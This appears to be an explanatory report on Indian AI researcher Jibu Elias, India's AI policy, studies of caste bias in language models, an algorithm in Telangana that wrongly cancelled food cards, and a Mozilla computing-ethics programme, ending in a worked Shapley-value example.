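# Jibu Elias on responsible AI and ethics in India

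## Jibu Elias's career and writings, and India's AI policy

Jibu Elias is an Indian researcher and writer on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). He helped build INDIAai, the Indian government's web portal on AI, and now leads a teaching programme in India for the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. His work focuses on responsible AI, which means building and using AI systems so that they are fair, safe and open to scrutiny, and so that someone is accountable for their effects.

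His central claim is that "responsible AI cannot be universal if it is not also contextual". He makes it in Elias (2026), *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. Context here includes the languages people speak, the data and money available, and the capacity of local regulators. He concludes that countries such as India should set their own priorities for AI instead of mostly responding to frameworks written elsewhere, as they have until now. He calls these countries the Global South, a loose name for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. He uses the term with reservations because he thinks it obscures the differences between them.

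### From technology journalism to Mozilla

Elias came to policy from journalism. According to the OECD's profile page, *Jibu Elias*, he covered new technologies for PC Mag and the Times of India Group, and studied international relations at the London School of Economics, specialising in China-India relations. He then worked as a senior AI researcher at NASSCOM, the trade body of India's technology industry, while also heading research and content at INDIAai, a government portal. These ties to industry and government are relevant when reading his early work on Indian AI.

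The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, says he spent five years at INDIAai. The exact date he left is unclear. World AI Cannes' conference page *Jibu Elias* still listed INDIAai as his current employer in February 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Jibu Elias* lists his INDIAai and Mozilla posts together in the present tense, so the two jobs overlapped. He had left INDIAai by February 2025, when *Gaining insights into transformative technologies and their social integration* (Koley and Elias, 2025), a case study for the International Science Council, gave his title as "Previous Chief Architect".

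At Mozilla he leads the Indian branch of the Responsible Computing Challenge, which brings ethics and social context into computing courses. He has also sat on OECD expert groups, including the Working Party on AI Governance, and the Stimson Center credits him with contributing to an update of the OECD AI Principles. OECD members and some other governments adopted these non-binding principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. India is not an OECD member, and Elias says countries like his usually have to respond to such standards after they are set. In this case he contributed to the standard himself, though the extent of his contribution is unclear.

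His other affiliations include a founding editorship at Springer's journal *AI and Ethics* and a Responsible AI fellowship at Stimson. Stimson has partnered with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI on the fellowship programme since 2023, which is relevant to one of the texts below.

### INDIAai and the IndiaAI Mission

Biographies of Elias differ on his role in creating the portal. Mozilla's *Jibu Elias* calls him the founder, while Siyahi, his literary agency, calls him the creator in its own *Jibu Elias*. The OECD profile lists him as "Chief Architect", and Stimson as "one of the chief architects". Stimson's description is the most modest and probably the safest, since the IT ministry and NASSCOM launched the portal jointly in May 2020.

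ET Edge's event page, *Jibu Elias*, states that he co-created India AI in 2018 and that it "grew into India's National AI Mission". The mission's history does not support this. The IndiaAI Mission is a funded government programme for computing power, data, models and skills. Koley and Elias describe its planning through the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which set up seven expert groups on AI. The groups reported in October 2023. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the mission that December at an international AI meeting in New Delhi, and in 2024 the government backed it with ₹10,371 crore, about $1.25 billion. Elias's own account of the mission's origins, in his Stimson case study *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, does not mention the India AI portal and traces the mission to the national AI strategy of 2018.

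The portal and the mission are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, pointed out in early 2024 that the new mission seemed to be separate from a "National AI Mission" that the prime minister's scientific adviser had launched in 2018. ET Edge's phrase fits that earlier mission better than it fits the portal or the new mission. Another host, Frankfurt School, calls INDIAai "The National Program on AI" on its page *Jibu Elias*. Even Koley and Elias use the same name for the portal, which held a roundtable on generative AI in February 2023, and for the wider initiative that includes the government's new AI research centres. The portal and the mission share a name and a ministry, and Elias ran content and research for the portal, but nothing in the record identifies him as an author of the mission.

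The mission has grown quickly. According to Elias, by mid-2025 it offered startups, students and researchers more than 34,000 high-end graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models, at a subsidised ₹67 (about $0.78) an hour. The government's earlier AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, had 656, by the AI Now Institute's count. The mission's data platform, AIKosh, opened in March 2025. Elias counted just over 360 datasets and models on it. By December, the government's Press Information Bureau counted more than 5,500 datasets and 251 models.

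### His texts and their tone

The earliest item is "AI for All", a video of just under four minutes dated 30 January 2023 on Elias's OECD profile. The OECD published an article with the same title that day. The article's listing names no author, but the video's description repeats sentences from the article almost word for word. Elias therefore probably wrote the article, and it is best to cite his authorship as probable.

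It reads like a brochure. While the United States and China run an "arms race", the article goes, India chose inclusion and empowerment. Most of the rest is a catalogue of government systems and startups. It gives particular room to India's digital public infrastructure, meaning shared national digital systems for identity, payments and records. Three of these systems recur throughout Elias's work:

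- Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number tied to a person's biometric data. The state uses it, among other things, to send subsidies directly to bank accounts.
- UPI is an instant payment system for mobile phones. In November 2022 it handled nearly 6 billion transactions among 260 million users.
- DigiLocker stores official documents such as driving licences and school marks.

The article also praises a system in the state of Telangana that checks pensioners' identities from a selfie. It leaves out what happens when the software fails to match a pensioner.

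Three years later, in his OECD essay of 15 February 2026, Elias is more careful. He still calls the infrastructure a success, but adds that it has raised questions about privacy, data security and the exclusion of people who lack documents or digital access. The texts in between do not fit well with the explanation that he became more candid after leaving a government-backed portal.

*Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar* (Hindi for society, government and market) is undated, but its figures run to mid-2025, after he had left. It is nearly as enthusiastic as the 2023 article. Elias says India's AI scene has gone from fragmented to cohesive and could serve as a blueprint for other countries, but he then lists fragmented collaboration among government, universities and industry as a problem still to solve. He forecasts that AI will add $450–500 billion to India's economy by 2025. NITI Aayog, the government's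 policy think tank, had cited that range from a NASSCOM report in 2021, and *AI for All* repeated it in 2023. By mid-2025 the target year was half over, and a measured result would have been more useful than the old forecast. Several of the case study's examples of good partnership involve Microsoft, Stimson's partner in the programme that published it.

He is just as positive in *India's AI Advantage Starts in the Classroom, Not the Cloud*, an undated interview he gave to MIT Sloan Management Review India as Mozilla's programme lead. He argues that India's strength does not lie in competing on computing power or capital alone, and that digital sovereignty (control over the technology a country depends on) is "no longer optional".

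Elias's sharpest writing is in his book *The New Divide*, which Westland Books published in 2026. In an extract on the news site ThePrint, *Intelligence is now a product. You can rent eloquence with a subscription*, he accuses AI companies of using predictions of human-level AI to attract investors and create urgency. His target is Silicon Valley, and he does not criticise the Indian state in the extract. He may have begun this critical work before he left INDIAai. In a description of the book that includes the phrase "As we leave 2023 behind", his agency, Siyahi, already promises a challenge to technology leaders' optimism about jobs. This dates the plan for the book to during or close to his last period at the portal.

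Elias's tone changed on one subject, the drawbacks of India's own digital systems. He didn't mention them in 2023, if the article is his, but briefly acknowledged them in 2026. Otherwise, he has been hard on foreign companies and gentle with Indian policy both before and after his departure.

Elias was also lead author of an INDIAai report, *Impact, Opportunity, and Challenges of Generative AI* (Elias and Raja). In June 2025 he spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. The forum was held in Lillestrøm, Norway, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum 2025*. Mozilla lists two more of his articles, "Truly Global AI Ethics and Culture Extend Well Beyond Abstract Discussions" and one on the role of governments in using AI for social purposes.

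| Text | Date | Kind | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI for All" video | 30 January 2023 | OECD video | Elias, while at INDIAai |
| *AI for All* | 30 January 2023 | OECD article | Unsigned, probably Elias |
| Elias and Raja | 2023 | INDIAai report | Elias as lead author |
| Koley and Elias | February 2025 | Case study, International Science Council | Joint |
| Internet Governance Forum | June 2025 | Talk | Elias |
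| *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar* | Mid-2025 or later | Case study, Stimson Center | Elias |
| MIT Sloan Management Review India | Undated | Interview | Elias, as the magazine quotes him |
| *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms* | 15 February 2026 | OECD essay | Elias |
| *The New Divide* | 2026 | Book | Elias |

### India's principles and its preference for voluntary rules

India had official principles for responsible AI before Elias wrote any of these texts. NITI Aayog published the national strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", picking out healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the fields that stood to gain most. In February 2021 it followed with seven principles, which Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, set out again in August with proposals for putting them into practice:

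1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog derived the list from the Indian Constitution and kept it compatible with international principles. The third item, which reflects the Indian setting most clearly, is that AI should not deepen historic divisions based on "religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth or residence" in education, employment or access to public spaces. Caste is a hereditary social ranking in South Asia that still affects work, marriage, housing and how others treat a person. On paper, the Indian government had accepted a good part of Elias's argument about context by 2021. Satish and Syal give a similar reason for it, that India's diversity, scale, inequality and digital divide create conditions in which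 the harms of AI can grow.

The principles were non-binding guidance. Satish and Syal proposed regulating AI in proportion to its risk. Government could let companies regulate themselves where the likely harm was low, but responsible practices would be mandatory for high-risk systems and for any AI that a public body buys. They also proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise each sector's regulators.

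The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry issued in November 2025, rely more heavily on voluntary measures by companies. The ministry decided against a separate AI law for now and is relying on these measures and on existing statutes, such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It adopted "innovation over restraint" as one of its guiding principles.

This makes one passage in *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar* hard to accept as written. Elias accurately describes the government's approach as "light-touch, innovation-friendly", but adds that it is "mandating bias audits, explainability protocols, and localized safeguards". (Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system gave a particular output.) The measures he then lists are weaker: the data protection law, an AI Safety Institute that is to set standards, and a programme that funds research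 into AI risk and fairness. The programme can pay researchers to develop an audit tool, but that does not oblige a bank or a welfare office to use it.

The AI Now Institute is much more critical of the same policies. It called India's approach to AI "more reactive than strategic", and argued that the talk of ethical regulation lets the government claim moral leadership abroad while gaining more control over AI at home. This is an interpretation of the government's motives, made before most of the mission's money was spent. But Elias himself later wrote as if much remained to be done on what Indian rules require. In his OECD essay, he asked governments to write evaluation checklists that set acceptable levels of error and bias, and guidance on when an official should overrule an AI recommendation.

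## Caste, language and the limits of imported fairness rules

Elias bases his principle that responsible AI must also be contextual on how most people will use the technology. More than half of the world's population lives in the Global South, he writes in *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, so truly global AI has to work under the conditions there. India alone has 22 official languages and thousands of dialects. Data, money and regulatory expertise are often scarce too. Developers who build for a rich country with one main language and strong regulators don't have to plan for these constraints.

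He therefore asks for "culturally grounded datasets", reliable translation, low-cost deployment, models for particular dialects and research on linguistic bias.

Concern about language is justified. *Cracks in the system*, an article in the Indian trade press, reports that almost no digitised text exists in Bodo, Konkani and Santali, though all three are official languages. Punjabi and Marathi have far more speakers but still lack broad collections of legal, technical and scientific writing. Indians also often switch languages mid-sentence, which is difficult for a model trained mostly on single-language text. In his Stimson case study, Elias points to two Indian efforts to close the gap. Bhashini, a government programme, offers speech and translation tools in more than 22 languages, and AI4Bharat, a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, builds open models for neglected languages.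 None of this shows how well the tools work for a Santali speaker.

Caste bias can be harder to notice than a bad translation because the output may still be fluent and confident. Fairness rules written for other countries also usually leave caste out. Elias does not mention caste in the OECD essay, the Stimson case study or his interview with MIT Sloan Management Review India, but others have researched it, and their work is a useful test of his general claim.

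### A loan system that passes the wrong check

Dalits are the people ranked lowest in the caste order, whom other castes historically treated as untouchable. A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Half are women, and 200 are Dalits, split equally between men and women. The lender's auditors follow a rule that covers only gender.

| Group | Applicants | Loans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
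| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Women | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Dalits | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 460 | 57.5% |

The top two rows and the bottom two describe the same 500 loans. The auditors see only the top two and pass the system. As long as the lender rejects Dalit men and Dalit women at the same rate, the low figure for Dalits lowers the averages for both sexes equally, so comparing men with women doesn't reveal it.

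The auditors' arithmetic is correct. Employment regulators in the United States use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. In the example, women pass easily, but Dalits are selected at about 35% of the rate for everyone else (20 divided by 57.5) and would fail badly. The American rule would have revealed the problem if anyone had applied it to caste.

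A gap like this is a reason to investigate, and the gender check does not detect it. The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because Dalit applicants might have lower incomes or shorter credit records, and a lender has reason to look at both.

The lender may never have asked about caste, but its system can still infer it from proxies, which are pieces of data that reveal a trait nobody entered. The surname Valmiki, for example, points strongly to a Dalit community, and Mishra to a dominant caste. A home district can also be a proxy, since caste groups are spread unevenly across India. So can an occupation, because caste decided for centuries who did which job. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, published in July 2026, the researcher David Sathuluri adds to the list colleges and the language people use about merit and affirmative action.

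Suppose the lender trains its model on old decisions, and its loan officers used to reject Dalits more often than other applicants. The model learns to give low scores to the surnames, districts and occupations common among the people they rejected. Removing surnames helps only a little if district and occupation together still reveal the applicant's caste. Removing occupation as well would discard legitimate evidence about income.

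Hiring works in a similar way. Companies now use software that ranks candidates against the companies' past hiring. In 2007 the economist Sukhadeo Thorat and the sociologist Paul Attewell sent identical job applications to more than 500 Indian companies, changing only the surname, and applicants with Dalit surnames got fewer invitations to interview (The India Forum, 2026). *AI is learning caste bias in India*, an opinion piece in ThePrint, reports that a recruiter in Bengaluru defended such software by explaining that it "just looks at data". That is true, but the data reflects this kind of discrimination in past hiring.

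Before Elias, Nithya Sambasivan and four colleagues argued in "Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond" (2021) that fairness rules work poorly when moved to other countries. In its summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the paper's warning against copying Western ideas of fair machine learning into every other country. Sambasivan and her colleagues wanted researchers to understand the institutions where their tools would be used, and to ask whether the people harmed would have any meaningful way to complain. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali argued that Western models are built around race and miss caste, the main line of inequality in India, Outlook Business reported in *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality*.

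### What tests of AI models have found

Zaveri and Shah (2025) ran five studies on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They compared Scheduled Castes (the official category for Dalits), Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous communities) and everyone else. The last group is very mixed and includes the Other Backward Classes, an official category for castes that also qualify for affirmative action.

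They first asked the models for 50 hypothetical names of people in each of 128 kinds of occupation. Scheduled Caste surnames never made up more than 4% of the names in any of nine broad divisions of work, and Scheduled Tribe surnames never more than 1%. Scheduled Castes make up 17.9% of India's workers, and Scheduled Tribes 15.8%.

The real gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Zaveri and Shah used a software tool that assigns each surname to the category in which it is most common. A Dalit whose surname is more common among other castes therefore counts as non-Dalit in the model's output, while the labour survey used for comparison does not rely on surnames.

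This objection has much less force against another of their studies, for which they picked 150 surnames that each indicated one category with a probability above 80%. They asked the models to invent a job, an education and an income for each person. GPT-3.5 gave 74% of the names from the "everyone else" group jobs that need more than 13 years of education. It gave 98% of the Scheduled Tribe names jobs that need less, and none of them an income above ₹50,000 a month. GPT-4 was less biased, but in the same direction. The pattern also held for the names of 6,077 MBA graduates of a leading management school. The models were given only the names, so the results show what they associate with a surname, but not that they would ignore a degree listed on a résumé.

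The hiring study comes closer to that question. In each of 1,000 rounds, Zaveri and Shah drew 12 engineering résumés at random, assigned surnames from each category to four of them, and asked the model to choose three candidates. Because they matched names to résumés at random, better qualifications cannot explain a steady preference for one group. A model with no preference would give a third of the places to the "everyone else" group.

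| Model | Share of places for "everyone else" | Share after seeing three past hires |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 37% |

With GPT-3.5, a candidate from the favoured group had about a 63% chance of making the shortlist, compared with 6% for a candidate from the other two groups. With GPT-4, the chances were 48% and about 14%.

The last column shows the effect of a simple remedy. Before asking for a shortlist, Zaveri and Shah showed the model the résumés of three people the firm had supposedly hired before, one from each category. The bias nearly vanished in GPT-4. But the model may just have copied the mix it was shown, and a firm that has hired only from dominant castes would show it résumés only from those castes.

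Both models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is thinner. Nilesh Christopher's investigation of OpenAI's products for MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, begins with Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish the English in an application for a sociology fellowship. It also changed his surname to Sharma, a name many Indians connect with high-caste privilege. The application didn't include his surname, and ChatGPT had apparently guessed "Sharma" from the "s" in his email address. The investigation also covered Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to a forum post, *Why AI Caste bias is more Dangerous than you think*, 3 of the first 10 images for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, including a dalmatian and a cat. The similarity between the words "Dalit" and "dalmatian" might explain the dalmatian, though not the cat.

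Researchers have also built tests specifically for India. One of these, DECASTE, found that models favoured upper-caste accounts even when the prompt was neutral or inclusive, according to *How AI risks reinforcing caste and inequality*, an opinion column in Governance Now. AcademicJobs' *Exposing Hidden Biases in Global AI Systems* presents another, IndiCASA, as an example for universities. The same article cites an Indian Express report from February 2026 that models pass obvious tests of caste bias but keep the hierarchy internally. A jobs website's paraphrase of a newspaper is weak support, but the claim would fit with developers having removed the insults without removing the underlying associations.

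Sathuluri's 2026 audit for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate provides more direct evidence. He gave the same prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. When he asked for the name of the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave names with dominant-caste surnames, such as "Amit Sharma". When he asked for the name of a person doing manual scavenging (clearing human waste by hand, which India has outlawed), Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki". Claude and Gemini gave surnames that indicated caste less clearly, and none of the three objected to the prompt.

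Grok did better on another task, where it was the most likely to keep the word "Dalit" in people's descriptions of themselves. When Sathuluri asked for a more polished version of an email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", Gemini cut the word. Claude kept it in one professional biography and dropped it from another. Grok had also produced the crudest stereotype, so a single score for caste bias would hide the difference between its results on the two tasks.

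The audit has serious gaps. Sathuluri does not give the model versions or say how often he ran each prompt, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. In one comparison, Gemini described "Sunita Kamble" as the founder of a sustainable packaging company and "Meena Sharma" as a health-technology founder with venture capital behind her, but the first names also differ, so the surname may not explain the different answers. The audit is enough to show that caste stereotypes still turn up in recent models, but not how common they are or whether they have become rarer since GPT-4.

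### Why more Indian data may not help

These findings support Elias's diagnosis more than his remedy. In the Stimson case study, Elias presents AIKosh, the government's data platform, as an answer to dataset bias and to the lack of local context in AI. Local data would help a model that can't read Santali, but it could make caste bias worse, because the prejudice is local too. Aindriya Barua, who built a tool to detect hate speech in Indian languages, told BehanBox that "any model will reproduce the same biases that exist in the real world". For example, a model trained on the records of the companies in Thorat and Attewell's experiment could learn caste bias from Indian data.

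The people missing from the data are also hard to add. In Google's *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, Sambasivan said engineers often assume they can fix bias with more data from different groups. In India, she said, the data might come mostly from middle-class men, because more than half the population had no internet access at the time. Collecting more data from the same sources would then mostly add more middle-class men.

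Zaveri and Shah encountered a version of this problem when they tried to correct the missing names. They asked for names in each of 641 districts instead of in India as a whole, and the Scheduled Caste share in GPT-4's answers rose to 12.6%. But the model gave nearly the same caste mix in every district, although the real mix varies widely. When they explicitly told the models to include every caste group, the models included more Dalit and tribal names but stereotyped them, concentrating them in the jobs that need the least education.

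Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue more broadly, in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, that researchers trying to fit AI to a culture tend to reduce it to fixed demographic categories or superficial facts, then measure how well a model reproduces them. They want interpretive, qualitative research as well. Their criticism applies to "culturally grounded datasets" unless someone asks whose version of the culture goes in. A dataset of Indian customs compiled mostly from upper-caste sources would be culturally grounded but would still leave Dalits out, or describe them as others see them.

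### Shared principles and local measures

People who oppose caste usually appeal to a principle wider than any one society's customs, that birth should not decide how others treat a person. Caste is itself a custom, so it would be very hard to criticise if being contextual meant that each society's customs decide what is fair. Sathuluri notes that United Nations human rights bodies regard caste discrimination as structurally comparable to racism, and NITI Aayog's 2021 principles already listed caste next to race and sex. There is also a practical argument for common standards, since a handful of companies sell the same models across the world and a developer needs some rules that hold in every country.

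The loan example supports this side. The lender's results violate a principle against penalising people for their birth, and they would have failed even an American rule of thumb. The check missed them because its list of groups was incomplete. That omission doesn't show that the principle behind the check is wrong, or that India needs a different one.

Elias wrote that responsible AI must "also" be contextual, and in the same essay he wants systems to respect human rights and democratic norms even where regulators are weak. He presents his proposals on language and safety as a way to reinforce the OECD AI Principles. He therefore seems to be asking for local categories, data and tests under principles that most countries already accept, and the research on caste strongly supports him.

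Critics of universal ethics reply that the shared principles are too vague to settle much, so whoever interprets them makes the real decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered" carry assumptions from the richer countries where they originated, including assumptions about whom AI is supposed to benefit. Goffi (2021), in *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, suspects that people invoke ethics to advance their own interests as well as to regulate AI. Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement. In Li's example, two groups may both value privacy, but only one accepts a less useful chatbot to protect it.

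This reply is somewhat persuasive in the case of caste. The lender needs to know which applicants are Dalits to produce the bottom half of the loan table. If it asks them, an auditor can find the bias, but a prejudiced loan officer or anyone who steals the file can also see who is Dalit. If it guesses from surnames, it will misclassify many people. A privacy rule that bars the lender from recording caste would protect applicants from exposure but make the unfairness impossible to measure. Nearly everyone's list of principles includes both privacy and fairness, without ranking them. Which should take priority depends on how dangerous it is to be known as a Dalit in a particular town, and Dalits who live there can judge that better than the people who wrote the list.

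## Accountability, transparency and work with communities

Even a well-chosen fairness rule has no effect unless someone applies it and has the power to stop a system that fails. In *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, Elias observes that many governments want AI for welfare, health and education but don't know how to buy, test or oversee it. He proposes tools that agencies could adopt "without specialised expertise", including checklists for error and bias, guidance on overruling AI, and procurement templates that require human oversight. He also wants shared methods for reporting incidents and auditing systems, and training for civil servants. He describes each tool in only a phrase or two, so readers need an example to work out what it would involve.

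### One welfare system, from purchase to appeal

Suppose an Indian state gives subsidised grain to 100,000 households, of which 10,000 are too well off to qualify. It plans to buy software that compares the ration list with vehicle, property and tax records and flags households that look too rich. In a trial, the software correctly flags 9,000 households and wrongly flags 4,500. It often confuses people who have similar names, so families with common names are wrongly flagged most often.

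| | Common names | Other names | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 10,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Eligible but flagged | 1,500 (15%) | 3,000 (3.75%) | 4,500 (5%) |
| Ineligible and flagged | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The official running the tender would fill in the evaluation checklist. The software is right about 94.5% of all households, so it would pass a checklist that requires 90% accuracy. Yet one in three of the families it flags is entitled to the grain. A stricter checklist would limit the share of eligible families that the software flags. The department would have to visit a random sample of homes to measure that share, because its own databases contain the errors it is looking for.

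Setting a bias threshold also requires choosing a measure of bias. The software flags eligible families with common names at four times the rate of other eligible families, but the vendor could truthfully reply that two-thirds of its flags are correct in each group. *MMM-fair* (2025) presents a software toolkit for exploring such trade-offs between definitions of fairness. When the penalty is losing food, the rate at which eligible families are flagged seems the better measure, but someone has to choose it and defend the choice, which is hard without the expertise Elias hopes agencies won't need.

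The procurement template would apply when the department writes the contract. It could forbid the software from cancelling a card until an official has reviewed the case. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 13,500 flags would take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Unless the department pays for reviewers, officials will probably approve flags in bulk.

Override guidance is for the official who visits a supposed car owner and finds no car. Without guidance, his superiors may blame him if he overrules the software and the family turns out to be rich, but they are unlikely to blame him for following the software. Written guidance could tell him what evidence is enough to overrule the software and protect him when he acts on that evidence.

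Each local office would see only a few such mistakes. If offices reported them to a central register, its staff could notice that a single name-matching fault had caused hundreds of them. The staff would also need the authority to suspend the software. The register would still miss families who never complain, but an independent auditor could find them by visiting a random sample of the households that lost their cards.

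Elias's list does not cover the last stage, the appeal. The tools he proposes are for officials, auditors and vendors, and none of the tools gives the family a right to advance notice, to a hearing before someone who can restore the card, or to grain while it waits. If the department ignored its own checklist, the family could not use that to get its card back. Elsewhere in the essay, Elias mentions "improved grievance mechanisms" as something India is already working on.

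### Telangana's cancelled food cards

The state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to match records about the same person across government databases. Divij Joshi found that it had similarly locked people out of welfare, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow research scrutinizing automated decision making systems India*. Joshi was a fellow of the foundation, where Elias now works.

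Joshi later co-wrote an investigation for Al Jazeera, *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). It begins with Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. Her family lost its subsidised food because the system had listed her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as a car owner, apparently confusing him with a man called Syed Hyder Ali. The family told officials that it had no car, but the officials trusted the software.

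Al Jazeera reported that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled cards through home visits. By that July officials had processed 205,734 cases and found that 15,471 households, about 7.5%, were eligible. Those cases were not a random sample, and the software may not have been behind every cancellation, so the rate can't simply be applied to all 1.86 million. Still, cancelling the cards of more than 15,000 eligible families is a serious failure, and home visits before the cancellations could have prevented much of it.

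The case also shows a weakness in how Elias writes about Aadhaar and India's other national digital systems. In the OECD essay he praises these systems but warns about exclusion, though only of people without documents or digital access. He then uses the warning to support Indian leadership, arguing that India's work on data protection, complaints and outreach could teach other countries about problems they will face too. In his interview with MIT Sloan Management Review India, he left out the warning, presented Aadhaar as an example of "inclusion-first" technology and called AI "the next logical layer".

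Bee's family had documents, and the state had plenty of data about the family, but they lost their food because the state linked one of those records to the wrong man. Giving everyone a document and a phone would not prevent this kind of exclusion, and adding AI to linked databases could make it more common.

Biometric checks can also fail people who are properly enrolled. At a session of the February 2026 summit covered in Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Paola Galvez Callirgos described a Peruvian farmworker who lost a food subsidy because an algorithm could not read her worn fingerprints. Many of the Indians who depend on subsidised grain also work with their hands. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact AI for Development* (2026), the lawyer Usha Ramanathan, a long-standing critic of Aadhaar, argues that Aadhaar meddled with the welfare state and that the current talk of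 "AI for development" continues the same project. The Telangana case alone doesn't prove a claim that broad, but it does show that the harm can reach people whom Elias's warning leaves out.

### The Responsible Computing Challenge

Elias's other approach to accountability is to change who builds the technology and what they learn first. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, the moderator asked him which community or policy initiatives had "proven most effective" in supporting responsible AI in emerging economies. He answered with examples from his own programme, the Responsible Computing Challenge (transcript in Digital Watch, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, 2025).

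He told the forum that ethics, accessibility and inclusion were almost entirely missing from mainstream computing courses in India. Digital Futures Lab's *Landscape Analysis Responsible Computing in India* (2022), a study done for Mozilla before the programme began in India, also found very few courses that promoted responsible computing. Students had little incentive to take them, and teachers doubted that many would. *Teaching Digital Accessibility in Computing Education* (2024) reports that very few computer science teachers cover accessibility, although the main international curriculum treats it as a core topic.

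The programme is small. In June 2024 it awarded nine Indian universities $25,000 each, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge announces first awardees in India* (2024). The money came from USAID, then the US government's aid agency.

One of the nine was Marian College Kuttikkanam in Kerala ("Merian College" in the transcript), which received its grant for a certificate course in digital access for people with disabilities. Elias said a first-year student there had built an AI accessibility widget that 30 websites around the world now used. Its name is "WebBeast" in the transcript but is probably WebEase, as spelled in his MIT Sloan interview. In that interview, WebEase is a browser extension that reads pages aloud and simplifies their text for people with dyslexia or poor sight. Readers install extensions and site owners install widgets, so either there are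 two versions or one of the descriptions is wrong.

Thirty websites is a respectable number for a first-year student, though far fewer than the more than 4,000 government sites claimed for the Indian government's free alternative, UX4G's *Accessibility Widget*. Neither number measures whether disabled people find the pages easier to use. A widget can enlarge text without repairing the code that a blind person's screen reader depends on.

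Elias also mentioned a design patent, which in India protects how a product looks and does not show whether it works. Marian College Kuttikkanam encourages such patents and, under its *IDEA2PATENT* scheme, pays for the designs it selects from student teams.

A better test would be to watch disabled people use the tool. At a 2024 seminar the college helped run, a manager from a Kerala state project on employment for people with disabilities stressed that they should be consulted during design, according to Mozilla Foundation's *RCC community explores equitable digital access in India*. Elias did not tell the forum whether the student had consulted any disabled people.

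The talk covered other student projects more briefly, including a WhatsApp game that trains physiotherapy students in diagnosis and a chatbot that teaches budgeting.

### How the Kottayam dashboards explain a decision

Elias then described three dashboards that the programme had developed with the FACTS-H Lab at the Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Kottayam, also in Kerala. The lab, another of the nine grant winners, appears in the transcript as "FactSets Lab" at "IIT Kottayam". *Responsible Natural Language Processing* (2025), an IIIT Kottayam training brochure, confirms the lab's name and its work on explainable machine learning but doesn't mention the dashboards.

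According to the transcript, the first dashboard explains decisions with "shared values", "biased audits" and fairness metrics. "Shared values" is almost certainly a mishearing of Shapley values, a standard way to divide a model's score among its inputs, though no document from the lab confirms this reading. Researchers already use Shapley values alongside fairness checks, for example on loan decisions in *Assessing Fairness and Transparency in Credit Scoring Using Explainable AI* (Kumar, Bairwa and colleagues, 2025).

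The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide what a group of players earn together. To apply it to a model, an analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

A hypothetical welfare model gives a household 50 points when it has no data on that household. In practice, this starting score is usually an average over many households. The score is 70 given only the household's income, 40 given only its district, and 55 given both.

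| Order | Change from income | Change from district |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 70: +20 | 70 to 55: −15 |
| District first | 40 to 55: +15 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Average | +17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to +5, the difference between the starting score of 50 and the final score of 55. Averaging is needed because the effect of each input depends on which inputs the model already has. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, compared with two orders for two inputs, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts.

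This household doesn't qualify if the cutoff is 60 points, and the family can see that its district lowered the score. That is useful, especially where a district is a proxy for caste. But the numbers are easy to misread. If the state stopped using the district, the family would gain 15 points, not the 12.5 it might expect, because the model gives 70 on income alone.

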